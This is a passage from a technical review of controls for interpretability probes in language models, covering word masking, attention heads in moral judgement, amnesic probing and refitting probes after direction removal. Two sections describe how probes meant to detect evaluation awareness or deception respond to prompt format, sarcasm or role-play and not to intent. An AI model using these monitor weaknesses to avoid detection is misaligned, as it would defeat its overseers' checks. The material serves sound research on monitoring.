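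The researchers had chosen these features using the same prompts they tested them on, so they repeated the test on the 227 new pairs. When "morally" was present, the features in all 14 sets were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive pairs as on moral ones. Without the word, their activation on moral pairs fell to between 1 and 33% of its previous level.

Other words in the same position served as controls. "Ethically" activated the features about four fifths as strongly as "morally", "socially" about half as strongly and "logically" about a third. All these words fit the sentence, so a missing word or broken grammar can't explain the differences. When "Morally speaking" opened the sentence, the features were hardly more active than with no cue. Since Liga and colleagues read the hidden state of the last token, most of these features seem to represent the word at that position.

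However, a smaller group of features, selected by comparing moral pairs with pairs about other norms, responded mainly to moral content in 11 of the 14 sets. The autoencoders also captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, and could have missed other moral information in the hidden states.

### Attention heads that judge more than morals

The attention heads gave a different result. Liga and colleagues ran each model on the worse phrase of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and recorded the change in the judgement, $e_h$. They converted these changes into shares:

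$$\text{share}_h = \frac{|e_h|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{h'}|}$$

In each model, the researchers selected ten heads that had much larger effects on moral than on control prompts, then compared these heads' combined share on new moral pairs with their share on pairs about other norms. The ratio was 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) without it. Both intervals lie between 0.8 and 1.25, the range they had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful difference. So these heads contribute about as much to judging a rude remark or a careless risk as to judging a cruel act.

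The heads may have an even broader role. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is at issue, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms.

To test whether the models depended on the heads, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their averages. On moral pairs, this removed a median of 23% of the preference with the word "morally" and 18% without it. On pairs about other norms, it removed 28% and 21%. The effect was larger on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement, where it removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios. Removing ten random heads removed 1 to 3%.

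Comparison with random heads shows that the selected heads are unusually important for the judgement, but not that they are specifically moral. Testing that requires a second control, the pairs about other norms. The result of the random control also depends on which layers the random heads come from. In tests on the moral pairs without "morally", the selected heads had a larger effect than any of the 20 random sets in 10 of the 14 models, but in only 8 when the random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones.

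In an earlier stage of the work, badly matched controls made most attention heads look specific to morality. These control prompts were about neutral matters, ended in phrases such as "is typically" and had their own lists of answer words. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of 512 heads had significantly different effects on moral and control prompts, and the average effect was 2.25 times as large on the moral ones. The ratio was 1.03 with controls that were about other norms, ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words as the moral prompts.

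Liga and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the selected heads' outputs. It was 83% accurate at identifying which of five standards a pair involved, where guessing would give 20%. But a classifier trained on ten random heads was equally accurate, and the selected heads contributed about equally to judgements under every standard, so the 83% accuracy does not show that the selected heads specialise in telling moral matters from other ones.

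### Posts about stress and mental illness

*The Divergence Hypothesis* includes a destructive control in its tests of mental-health classifiers, which use hand-made features rather than hidden states. One classifier uses 154 stylistic features, such as sentence length, punctuation and how often words from broad categories occur. The table shows how this classifier's F1 score for detecting stress changed under four masks, with 95% intervals.

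| What the mask leaves | 715 Reddit posts | 2,863 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | −0.006 (−0.037 to 0.023) | −0.034 (−0.052 to −0.017) |
| Function words | −0.003 (−0.031 to 0.025) | −0.098 (−0.118 to −0.078) |
| Content words | −0.016 (−0.041 to 0.010) | −0.049 (−0.063 to −0.033) |
| Scrambled parts of speech | +0.003 (−0.018 to 0.025) | −0.080 (−0.096 to −0.063) |

The paper takes the first row as evidence that the classifier doesn't rely mainly on words. On the Reddit posts, however, even the destructive control in the last row did no measurable harm. This control is meant to confirm that the test can detect damage. Because it didn't, the stable scores in the other rows are weak evidence about what the classifier needs.

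The tweets are more informative. Scrambling the parts of speech lowered the classifier's score by 0.080, while replacing the words with their parts of speech in normal order lowered it by 0.034. The classifier evidently used some information from the words, but kept about 95% of its score without them.

Another of the paper's classifiers scored 0.037 higher with only parts of speech left, also on the Reddit posts. Better use of sentence structure is unlikely to explain the rise, because scrambling that structure raised the score by 0.049 (0.023 to 0.076), at least as much as leaving it intact did.

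None of these conditions compares masking a few stress words with masking the same number of other words. Murarka, Radhakrishnan and Ravichandran (2020), in *Detection and Classification of mental illnesses on social media using RoBERTa*, came closer to the first half of this comparison. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort Reddit posts into five illnesses and a "none" class, then changed words in the test posts without retraining it. In a post from the bipolar forum, for example, they removed "bipolar" but left "depressed" in place.

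| Change to the test set | F1, posts | F1, titles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Synonyms for about 10% of the other words | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Name of the correct illness removed | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Name replaced with "illness" | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Name replaced with a different illness | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Removing the diagnosis lowered the score for posts by 0.11. The only comparison with other words is the synonym test, which lowered the score by 0.03. This is a weak control because a synonym keeps most of a word's meaning and leaves no word missing. Murarka and colleagues didn't remove random words and reported no confidence intervals, so the difference of 0.08 isn't an estimate of reliance on the diagnosis.

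Masking only the target word can also leave misleading words in the post. If a post contains both "bipolar" and "depressed", removing "bipolar" leaves "depressed" as the only diagnosis, which points to the wrong class. The word "depression" occurred in 31% of the bipolar posts, so some of the fall may come from these remaining words as well as from the loss of the correct one. Separate results for posts with a competing diagnosis would show how much they contribute.

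The choice of replacement word also affects the result. Murarka and colleagues expected that replacing words with "illness" would do less harm than deleting them, because it keeps some of the meaning, but on posts it did considerably more. A word that seems neutral to a person can be evidence for one of the classes.

The test set still included posts without the diagnosis, which made the fall smaller. The classifier still had an F1 of 0.75 after the removal, so it must also have used other cues. The static-vector results show that those cues could just be other words.

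### Changing the cue instead of hiding it

A researcher can also leave the suspicious cue in place and make it point to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* does this with requests to an AI assistant. In one request, the user states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the assistant must look up live data, but the answer is already in the request.

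Each misleading request targets one of the three axes on which the probes classify requests. These are the results for the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, with a classifier that only counts words and word pairs for comparison:

| Does the request need ... | Probe, ordinary requests | Probe, misleading requests | Word counts, misleading requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| outside information? | 97.3% | 72.7% | 61.0% |
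| processing, such as arithmetic? | 97.3% | 67.1% | 44.3% |
| a change in an outside system? | 99.2% | 97.3% | 79.5% |

The probe lost 25 to 30 points on two axes and only 2 on the third. GPT-5 wrote the misleading requests for all three axes, so their artificial style alone is unlikely to explain the large losses. The third axis may be easier because the researchers labelled its requests by their explicit verbs. For example, "find a hotel" counts as making no change even if the user hopes to book a room. A probe that recognises such verbs will be right on this axis, so its success there is little evidence that it detects more than the words themselves.

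Probes on three other models performed similarly. Across the four models, the probes labelled 58 to 62% of the misleading requests correctly on all three axes, compared with 36 to 39% for three classifiers that used only the text. One of those classifiers used sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate network computes for whole sentences, so the probes' advantage isn't only over word counts. The study lacks a version of each misleading request without the false cue, such as the same question about a report titled "Cable List". If accuracy recovered with the neutral title, the cue would be responsible for the errors, rather than the difficulty of the question.

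Sometimes the suspected cue is a prompt's layout rather than a word. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, usually by contrasting benchmark questions with requests from real users. Benchmark questions also have a recognisable layout, such as four lettered options. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied the purpose and format of prompts separately. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama 3.1 8B labelled "evaluation".

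| Test prompts | Probe trained on benchmark questions and casual user requests | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test prompts in casual form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The output of the usual kind of probe tracked the prompt's format almost perfectly. Devbunova had a language model rewrite the user requests, and a control ruled out the rewriting itself as the trigger. When the same model rewrote the requests in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe flagged almost none of them. Masking one word and a control word would probably have missed this problem, because the format spans the whole prompt.

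The second probe seems to have learned the purpose of a prompt, but the evidence is weaker. Its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts, and the casual "test" prompts were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources instead. New casual "test" prompts from a different source would help settle this.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried a similar test on two probes for deception in Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had trained one on instructions to complete facts honestly or deceptively, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues gave them responses that contain false or deceptive statements without any attempt to fool the user:

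| Honest response | Share flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a game of giving wrong answers, an actor reciting a lie | 87–100% |
| A false belief of a medieval peasant | 96% by the role-play probe, 4% by the other |
| An alien's description of Earth, a paraphrase or a translation of a lie | Below 36% |

The high rates are strong evidence that these probes can flag a response without any intent to deceive, but they don't show which cue the probes respond to. Gupta and colleagues suggest role-play, false statements or deception as a topic. False content can't be the whole explanation, because the actor, the paraphrase and the translation all repeat lies, yet the probes flagged the actor far more often. Other differences between the responses could also affect the scores, though. Each score is an average over all the tokens of a response, so a harmless introduction may lower a paraphrase's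 score, and the translation is in Spanish. An actor reciting a true line would be a better control, since only the truth of the line would change.

A false alarm also depends on the threshold. If real lies scored higher than sarcasm, a stricter threshold might separate them. Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes.

### What each kind of test establishes

Masking a word, writing text without it, and using it where it is misleading test different things about a probe. Three hypothetical probes for danger illustrate this. One detects only the word "gun", another adds up words associated with danger, as an averaged-vector classifier does, and the third uses the whole scene.

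| Test sentence | Detects "gun" | Adds up words | Uses the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked: "He loaded the ___ and pulled the trigger" | Misses the danger | Probably correct | Probably correct |
| Keyword-free: "The ice gave way beneath the skaters" | Misses the danger | Correct if it has learned suitable words | Correct |
| Misleading: "The museum keeps the duke's gun behind glass" | False alarm | Possible false alarm | Correct |

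Of these tests, only masking with a control word measures how much a probe depends on a particular word in ordinary sentences. It can't show that the probe uses meaning when that word is gone, because the other words may be enough for the probe to classify the sentence.

A probe that does well on texts without the word "gun" doesn't require that word, but it may still react to every mention of a gun. Keyword-free texts therefore can't measure how much a probe relies on a word when it is present. Tests with these texts also need a static-vector baseline and neutral texts of similar length, style and detail.

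A researcher can use misleading texts to test whether a cue overrides the rest of the text. A high error rate on them doesn't measure reliance on the cue in everyday use, where it usually points to the right answer. Unusual texts may also be harder to classify, so each one needs a matching version with a neutral word in place of the cue. If "gun" caused a false alarm in the museum sentence, replacing it with "clock" should correct the error, while replacing "duke" with "king" should make little difference.

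None of these tests fully separates the probe that adds up words from the one that uses the scene. The researcher can separate them by reordering the same words, as in "The guard took the gun from the robber" and "The robber took the gun from the guard". These sentences have identical averaged word vectors, so a classifier that uses only vocabulary must give both the same score. A probe that gives the second sentence a higher danger score must be using information about who has the gun.

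## When masking misses reliance, and what removal inside the model adds

A probe can rely heavily on "gun" and still show almost no excess drop. The sentence may contain a second cue for the same label, or the language model may infer the missing word from its context. Masking several words together can reveal some of this reliance. Researchers can also remove information from the hidden states instead of the text, but this tests something different.

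### Two cues, either of which is enough

Suppose a danger probe gets 95% right on 200 invented sentences like "The tall man loaded the gun and slowly pulled the trigger". It still gets 95% right when "gun", "trigger", or a control word such as "man" is masked alone, so both cues have an excess drop of zero. Masking "gun" and "trigger" together lowers accuracy to 35%.

Masking two words lowers accuracy more than masking one, even when the probe relies on neither, so the joint test needs its own control, with two control words masked in the same sentence. If the probe gets 92% right on that control, the joint excess drop is 92 − 35 = 57 points.

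The researcher can measure how far the cues replace each other by comparing the joint drop $D_{ab}$ with the two separate drops:

$$\text{redundancy} = D_{ab} - D_a - D_b$$

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) defines an "OR interaction" for any number of words, and for two words its formula reduces to this one. Its example is a review that calls a movie "boring and disappointing". Either adjective is enough to make the review negative, so the effect disappears only when both are masked.

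The drops should be in log-odds, because accuracy can make two independent cues look redundant:

| How the score depends on the cues | Intact | "gun" masked | "trigger" masked | Both masked | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cue adds 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Either cue is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 |

Both probes are right in the first three conditions and wrong in the last, so their accuracies are identical. In the top row, masking one word lowers the score, and the usual comparison in log-odds would detect the reliance. In the bottom row, the reliance shows up only when both words are masked together. The general damage from missing words may not be additive either, so the researcher should calculate the same quantity for two control words and subtract it.

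A linear probe can behave like the bottom row because the language model combines the cues before the probe reads them. Attention might carry much the same information about a weapon to the final token, whichever word is present. A classifier that averages static word vectors can't do this because each word makes its own fixed contribution.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that redundancy is very common in neural networks, so methods that remove one component at a time probably miss many causes. It also describes preemption, in which one cause switches off the effect of another, so researchers can see the second cause only after removing the first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example with two internal nodes, A and B, that both copy the input, and an output that is on if either node is on. Keeping either node or both reproduces the output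 perfectly, so the output alone can't show whether the right explanation is A, B or both.

The researcher often doesn't know the second cue, but she can look for it by masking "gun" in every sentence and then masking each remaining content word in turn. If "trigger" hardly mattered before but matters a lot with "gun" masked, it is a candidate. She should confirm the pair on new sentences, because the largest of many drops is partly due to chance. Testing pairs would miss three redundant cues, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every extra word. Shapley values, used earlier for word positions, average over all these combinations, so they don't reduce the number to test.

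Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured how little a single word usually matters. They fine-tuned BERT on three tasks and then deleted words from the test texts without retraining:

| Task | Average length in tokens | Intact accuracy | Drop, one token deleted | Drop, about half the tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 20 | 87.8% | 3.5 | 16.4 |
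| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 24 | 90.9% | 4.9 | 25.7 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 299 | 69.1% | 1.1 | 17.9 |

These results show that removing one word normally causes a small drop, even when a classifier needs the text as a whole. The drop was smallest for the longest texts, where the most other evidence remained. However, these classifiers aren't probes, and the one-token drops aren't target drops because the deleted tokens include many unimportant ones.

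### When the model fills the gap

BERT learned to predict masked words from their context, so a mask token may not hide much from it. In their work on amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues masked one word at a time and trained probes on BERT's hidden state at the masked position. The probes identified the hidden word's coarse part of speech, such as noun or verb, with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 92.3% when the word was visible. Always giving the most common answer would score 31.8%. BERT's own output layer predicted the exact word 57% of the time.

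The same thing can happen to a danger probe, although a specific noun is harder to infer than a part of speech, and the part-of-speech probes had been trained on masked positions. If BERT infers "gun" in "He loaded the ___ and pulled the trigger", the hidden states may still contain the features the probe relies on. If they do, the probe's score hardly falls, although it would have fallen if those features had been removed.

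Averaging over weighted substitutes from a language model makes the problem worse, because the original word is usually one of them. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the language model gives the original word and $f$ is the classifier's probability for its label, the measured importance is

$$f(x) - \sum_v p(v)\, f(v) = \sum_{v \neq x} p(v)\,\bigl(f(x) - f(v)\bigr) \le 1 - p(x)$$

Replacing a word with itself changes nothing, so the original word cancels out. If the model gives the original word a probability of 98%, that word's importance can't exceed 0.02 on the probability scale, however much the classifier relies on it.

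Pham and colleagues give the example "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", paired with a sentence about people preparing cars for racing. The sentences contradict each other because of the balloons. But BERT predicts "hot" with a probability above 0.999, "air" with 0.99 and "balloons" with 0.96, so each word gets an importance score near zero. The researchers then replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random ones, three separate times, and the scores stayed near zero. The scores evidently depended more on BERT's confidence than on the classifier.

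This affects a large share of words. BERT's first guess was the original word for 49 to 65% of tokens across the three tasks, with an average probability above 0.8 for those correct guesses. Among words that human annotators had marked as important, its first guess was right for 41% in the film reviews and 69% in the paragraphs.

To check for this with a masking control, a researcher can sort sentences by the surprisal of the target word. If the excess drop is near zero where the context makes "gun" obvious and large where it doesn't, the probe relies on the word even if the average drop is small. Sorting doesn't show whether the model inferred "gun" or the probe used "trigger" directly, since both are more likely in sentences where "gun" is easy to guess. This distinction matters to someone who wants to know whether the probe detects danger or just guns, but not to someone who only wants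 to know whether the word has to appear in the text.

### One word, many hidden states

Even with the word in place, other positions also carry information about it. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, used five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". They trained small networks to predict a property of one word from another word's hidden state, such as whether "lawyer" is singular from the hidden state of "questioned". Static word vectors of the other words performed at chance, so any success had to come from information the language model had moved between tokens.

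In GPT, the subject's number, gender and animacy (whether it is a living thing) were almost perfectly readable from every later token. Animacy was more readable from the verb and object than from the subject's own hidden state. BERT also spread number and animacy across the whole sentence, but gender was only about 75% readable away from the noun. Adding words between the subject and the verb changed this pattern little.

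Tokens before the subject told the probes nothing in GPT, which reads from left to right.

Identifying the exact word was harder. Choosing among 30 nouns, Klafka and Ettinger's classifiers did far better than chance but well below 100%. They suggested that models may not need to store neighbouring words in such detail. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) has since proved that, in left-to-right transformers, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. It also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states at one layer, by running the model on each possible next token until the result matches. So the exact words are there in principle, but this search is much more powerful than a linear probe, and the proof doesn't show that a probe could read them.

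This spread is one reason removing a word from the text differs from removing information from the hidden states. Masking "gun" in the text prevents the model from computing anything from that word, at any layer or position. Suppose the researcher instead sets the hidden state of "gun" to zero after layer 10. A probe that reads the final token at layer 10 gives the same score, because the final token received its information about "gun" in earlier layers. She would be wrong to conclude that the probe doesn't rely on the word.

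A mask removes one word and everything that word contributes, whereas removal inside the model usually targets a property, such as part of speech or danger, regardless of which words it came from.

### Amnesic probing step by step

Elazar and colleagues used this kind of removal to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs when it predicts words. The method has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states. If it does no better than the most common answer, there is nothing to remove.

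2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses, train a new classifier on what remains, and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new classifier scores within one percentage point of the most common answer. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

3. Pass the altered hidden states to BERT's prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

4. As a control, remove the same number of random directions from the original hidden states and measure accuracy again.

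5. As a second control, add the correct value of the property back as extra numbers and train a new prediction layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss came mainly from the property and not from other information that went with it.

If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything to be removed, the altered hidden state is

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

Step 4 has the same logic as masking a control word, so only damage beyond that of a random removal is evidence that BERT uses the property. BERT's accuracy on intact hidden states was about 94%, and these were the results:

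| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of name, such as person or place | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical role | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing coarse part of speech caused a drop of 32 points, while removing random directions caused a drop of about 4, which is good evidence that the prediction layer uses the property. Grammatical role had by far the largest drop, 87 points, and would look like the most important property in the table without the control, but removing random directions accounted for 82 of those points.

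The second control also indicates that removing grammatical role removed other information. With the labels added back, accuracy was 97.3% for coarse part of speech but only 73.8% for grammatical role. The extra training raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing is missing, so full recovery would be 97 or 98%.

Elazar and colleagues also removed coarse part of speech from earlier layers and then ran BERT's remaining layers. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, new probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers could have rebuilt the property from information that a linear classifier can't detect, or from BERT's special tokens, which the researchers left unaltered. A property removed from one layer can therefore return in later layers, much as BERT can restore a masked word.

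### When the random control destroys everything

Each hidden state in this version of BERT has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments and compared INLP with two methods that change the hidden states less.

Mean projection needs no classifier. For each class, such as nouns, it subtracts the average hidden state of all the others from the average for that class, then removes the resulting directions in one step. LEACE uses a formula that provably removes all linear information about the property while changing the hidden states as little as possible. For grammatical role, detailed part of speech and coarse part of speech, these methods removed 41, 45 and 12 directions, while INLP removed 779, 765 and 240.

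| Removed from the hidden states | Grammatical role | Detailed part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Property, by INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Same number of random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Property, by mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Same number of random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| Property, by LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
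| Same number of random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing grammatical role or detailed part of speech, so by the rule in step 4, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses either property. With the other methods, removing random directions did almost no damage, and all three properties mattered.

The number of directions removed explains the INLP result. Removing 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves nothing, so the 4.7% presumably comes from the prediction layer always predicting the same common token. For detailed part of speech, the original study removed 585 directions, leaving 183, while the repetition needed to remove 765, leaving three. This is probably why the random control scored 56.5% in the original study and 4.9% in the repetition.

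INLP's directions also overlap. In a version of the experiment with masked words, removing 738 INLP directions reduced the number of independent dimensions in the data by only 425. Random directions are almost certain to be independent of one another, so the random control removed more dimensions than INLP, which it was supposed to match. The average cosine similarity between original and altered hidden states, which is 1 if their direction hasn't changed, was 0.50 after INLP and 0.19 after the random removal.

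The gentler methods have the opposite mismatch. For grammatical role in the same experiment, the similarity was 0.81 after mean projection and 0.97 after removing 41 random directions. Because the random control barely changed the hidden states, it is fairly easy for a method to have a larger effect, as when the control in a masking comparison is a function word. Adding the labels back in step 5 therefore provides important evidence. It restored accuracy for grammatical role to 96.8% after mean projection, but only to 87.1% after INLP.

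Dobrzeniecka and colleagues make a convincing case against INLP here, although they tested only BERT and report single runs. The size of an effect still depends on the removal method. Removing grammatical role lowered performance by 14.5 points with mean projection and 6.9 with LEACE, each relative to its own random control.

### Refitting the probe after a removal

Many researchers remove only one direction, the probe's own weight vector $w$, and then check how the language model's output changes. Removing the component of $h$ along $w$ makes $w \cdot h'$ zero, so the trained probe gives every text the same score, $b$. The probe therefore fails completely whether it had relied on "gun" or on the whole scene.

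*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the information usually survives removal of the probe's direction. The experiments used small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe trained on the altered hidden states was within 0.02 of the starting accuracy in 58 of 60 runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

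For example, suppose the hidden state contains the label $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The model's output gets worse if the rest of the model uses the first copy, but stays the same if it uses the second. The two copies are redundant in the same way as the words "gun" and "trigger" in the input.

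The size of the change in the model's output therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the property. In the bracket task, removing one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but a refitted probe still recovered the nesting depth perfectly. In the odd-or-even task and another task about reordering items, removing one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. When Jiang used INLP to remove up to 100 directions, accuracy above chance fell by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Random removals of the same size reduced it by at most 4%.

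In the bracket task, removing 100 of 128 directions at random reduced performance by 31 to 64%, which was too destructive for a useful control. Jiang therefore compared the removals at 32 directions, where the transformer's performance fell by 83% with the probe's directions and 4% with random ones. Another control removed single random directions along which the hidden states varied about as much as along the probe's direction. This reduced performance by at most 0.4%, so the amount of variation removed doesn't alone explain the damage from removing the probe's direction.

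One run shows a limit of the method. After INLP had removed 23 directions, a new probe did no better than guessing, but the model solved the task as well as before. The model may have used information that a linear probe can't detect.

The refitting result also holds in much larger models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to identify which of 11 languages a maths problem was in. They then removed ten directions that distinguish the languages' average hidden states. The original probes' accuracy fell to between 24 and 36% in three models and to 94.6% in the fourth. Refitted probes stayed above 99.7% in all four.

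Removing ten random directions left the original probes at 100%. But removing the ten directions along which the hidden states vary most, chosen without language labels, also seriously reduced the probes' performance in the same three models. With only the random control, Punglia and colleagues could have concluded that the original probes failed specifically because they had lost language information.

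### Removing the wrong centroid

A better control removes a vector of the same kind, but one that belongs to a different text. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, did this with about 2,000 short sentences and DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. To represent a sentence's grammar, they averaged the hidden states of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. To represent its meaning, they averaged those of its translations into six languages. They call each average a centroid, and removed the sentence's component along it:

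$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot c}{|c|^2}\, c$$

In the control, they permuted the centroids, so that each sentence lost its component along the centroid of an unrelated one. Two tests measured the effect. One was a linear classifier that identified the sequence of parts of speech, and the other checked whether a sentence's paraphrase was among the three most similar candidates. The table gives the best result across all layers:

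| Centroid removed | Grammar classifier | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Grammar, right sentence | 10% | 90% |
| Grammar, unrelated sentence | 81% | 85% |
| Meaning, right sentence | 85% | 66% |
| Meaning, unrelated sentence | 85% | 83% |

The wrong centroid is also an average of real hidden states, so removing it takes away much of what sentences have in common. Removing a random direction would barely affect this shared part. The difference between 10% and 81% is therefore good evidence that the right centroid contains information about that grammatical pattern. The comparison across rows is also useful, because removing the meaning centroid did not harm the grammar classifier. The paraphrase test still succeeded 66% of the time without the meaning centroid, so a single average captures only part of a sentence's meaning.

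The same idea can be adapted to test whether a danger probe relies on "gun". The researcher takes sentences with "gun", replaces it with "thing", and averages the difference between the two hidden states. If $u$ is this average, scaled to length 1, removing it from a new sentence changes the probe's score to

$$z' = z - (h \cdot u)(w \cdot u)$$

The change is large only if the sentence's component along $u$ and the probe's weight on $u$ are both large. Suppose $h \cdot u$ is 5 and $w \cdot u$ is 0.6, so the score falls by 3. For the control, she makes a direction for "cashier" in the same way. If the sentence's component along that direction is also 5 but the probe's weight on it is 0.1, the score falls by 0.5, and the difference between the two drops is 2.5.

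This test leaves no gap in the text, so the language model has no missing word to infer. But the average difference between "gun" and "thing" partly reflects danger, because sentences with a gun usually describe more dangerous scenes. Removing that difference would therefore also lower the score of a probe that detects danger from the whole scene. Acevedo and colleagues could separate grammar from meaning by averaging over unrelated sentences, but it is much harder to separate a word from the property it signals this way.

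### What each removal tests

The methods differ in what they remove and in what the researcher measures afterwards:

| Removal and measurement | About the probe | About the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask "gun" or a control word, keep the probe | How much its score depends on the word's presence in the text | Nothing about what its output needs |
| Mask two cues or two control words, keep the probe | Whether it can use one cue in place of the other | Nothing about what its output needs |
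| Remove the direction for "gun" or for another word, keep the probe | How much weight it gives to that direction | Nothing, unless the model continues from the altered states |
| Remove the probe's own direction, refit the probe | Whether another probe can do the same job | Whether the property is still linearly readable at that layer |
| Remove every direction that a linear probe can use, run the model | Nothing about its reliance on one word | Whether its output depends on those directions, if a matched random removal does less damage |

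The last row applies to the model's output for a particular task. The removed directions may serve other purposes, as the attention heads for moral judgement did. Removing the directions that represent danger from the hidden states could impair a model's predictions because the same directions also carry information about violence, weapons or urgency.
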